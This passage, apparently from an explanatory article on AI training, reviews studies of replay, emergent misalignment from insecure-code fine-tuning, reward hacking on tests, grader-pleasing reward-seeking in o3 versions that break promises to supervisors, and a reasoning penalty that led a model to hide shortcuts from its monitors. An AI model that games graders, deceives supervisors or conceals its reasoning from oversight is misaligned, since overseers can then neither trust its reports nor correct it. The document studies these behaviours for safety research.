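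Brennan and colleagues then checked whether small neural networks behave like the counting agent. Each network received two numbers, one for how valuable the task was and one for how much the rule mattered, and chose between finishing the task and obeying the rule. There were 144 such situations, and in 60 of them the simulated humans never rewarded breaking the rule. After about 139 lessons in each situation, the researchers began to reward only finishing the task. Some networks learned to predict which action would be rewarded and chose each action in proportion to that probability. Others used reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions. Networks with replay practised on all their earlier lessons as well as the newest one. The table shows how often the networks broke the rule in the 60 situations:

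| Learner | Opposite lessons per situation | Breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Counting agent | 21 | 13% |
| Prediction, with replay | 21 | 12% |
| Prediction, without replay | 3.5 | Over 97% |
| Reinforcement learning, with replay | 21 | Almost none |
| Reinforcement learning, without replay | 10 | 100% |

With both methods, replay preserved earlier lessons, including bad ones. When about 14 task-only lessons per situation came first, the prediction network with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 139 lessons in good conduct. Without replay, the network broke the rule less than 10% of the time after about 30 lessons in total.

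A developer can imitate replay by mixing examples from earlier stages into later ones. Brennan and colleagues propose testing this on a language model but have not done so. Their networks are far simpler than any chatbot.

### Narrow training with wide effects

A later stage can also weaken a norm without contradicting it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of non-programming questions about a fifth of the time. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model had apparently learned something more general from examples in which an assistant harms an unsuspecting user.

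Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Brennan and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which models that learned to exploit the tests in programming tasks later behaved badly in unrelated safety tests. Further safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chats, but they still misbehaved when working as agents. The last stage overrode the earlier training only in situations like those it had covered.

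Preferences can even spread through material that seems unrelated to them. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer 5,000 questions from a set on mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models picked up some of the preference of the model that had written the answers.

### Learning to please the grader

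A model trained by reinforcement learning may also learn to do whatever it predicts will earn reward from the grader, the process that scores its attempts. This tendency, called reward-seeking, is hard to detect because the model behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If the copies care only about what their developers want, the first should be more honest than the second.

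The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version had already broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. But because its honesty depended on whether it thought honesty would be rewarded, it had not internalised the norm by the standard we would apply to a person.

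The late version also followed the grader's preferences more on trivial matters, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks in code, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

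These results come mainly from programming tasks, and the versions of o3 were not the finished product. Safety training might remove the tendency, but Højmark and colleagues give a good reason to doubt it. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants already scores well in safety training, so the training has little to correct. They expect the problem to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, because pleasing the grader earns reward in almost any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

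### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers see when a model plans to take a shortcut. Penalising such plans may just teach the model to leave them out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which this seems to have happened. According to the extract quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words about cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

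If the signs of cheating fairly measure how often the model cheated, then for every 100 shortcuts it took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Reading the reasoning was still useful, since it revealed about 80 of the 126, but it missed about four times as many shortcuts as before. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to leave more shortcuts unmentioned.

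### Predictions 2, 3 and 4

Prediction 2 was that penalties suppress a habit while good examples replace it. None of these experiments compared the two on the same habit. Google's run fits the first half, since the penalty changed what the model wrote but the cheating continued. Brennan's networks provide some indirect evidence about the second half. When the researchers doubled the task's value, taking it beyond anything in training, the reinforcement learning networks broke the rule 69% to 83% of the time, though they had almost never broken it at familiar values. Two of the networks trained to predict rewards broke it only 8% to 9% of the time. A third, which received an extra signal marking where the rule applied, broke it 43% of the time, so learning to predict what people reward isn't a reliable safeguard either. The prediction is plausible but needs a direct test on a language model.

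Prediction 3, that reinforcement learning will not overturn a rule the model never breaks, has mixed support. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO learns little when a model keeps giving the same answer. For example, if a model gives the Republican answer 99.9% of the time and answers each question eight times, all eight answers will agree in about 99% of cases, so there will be no difference between them to learn from. This could explain why some copies never became balanced. But the small reinforcement learning network without replay stopped following a rule it had almost never broken, probably because it generalised from the other 84 situations, where finishing the task had often been rewarded. Emergent misalignment is a similar exception in much larger models. Reinforcement learning will therefore leave a rule that a model never breaks in place only if the model doesn't learn to break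 it from other tasks.

Prediction 4 was that a rule trained ten times as much takes ten times as much opposing training to reverse. The prediction network with full replay followed this pattern when the researchers varied the amount of earlier training, while networks without replay forgot the rule almost at once. The prediction failed in Ji and colleagues' experiments with language models, possibly because fine-tuning doesn't normally replay all the earlier examples.
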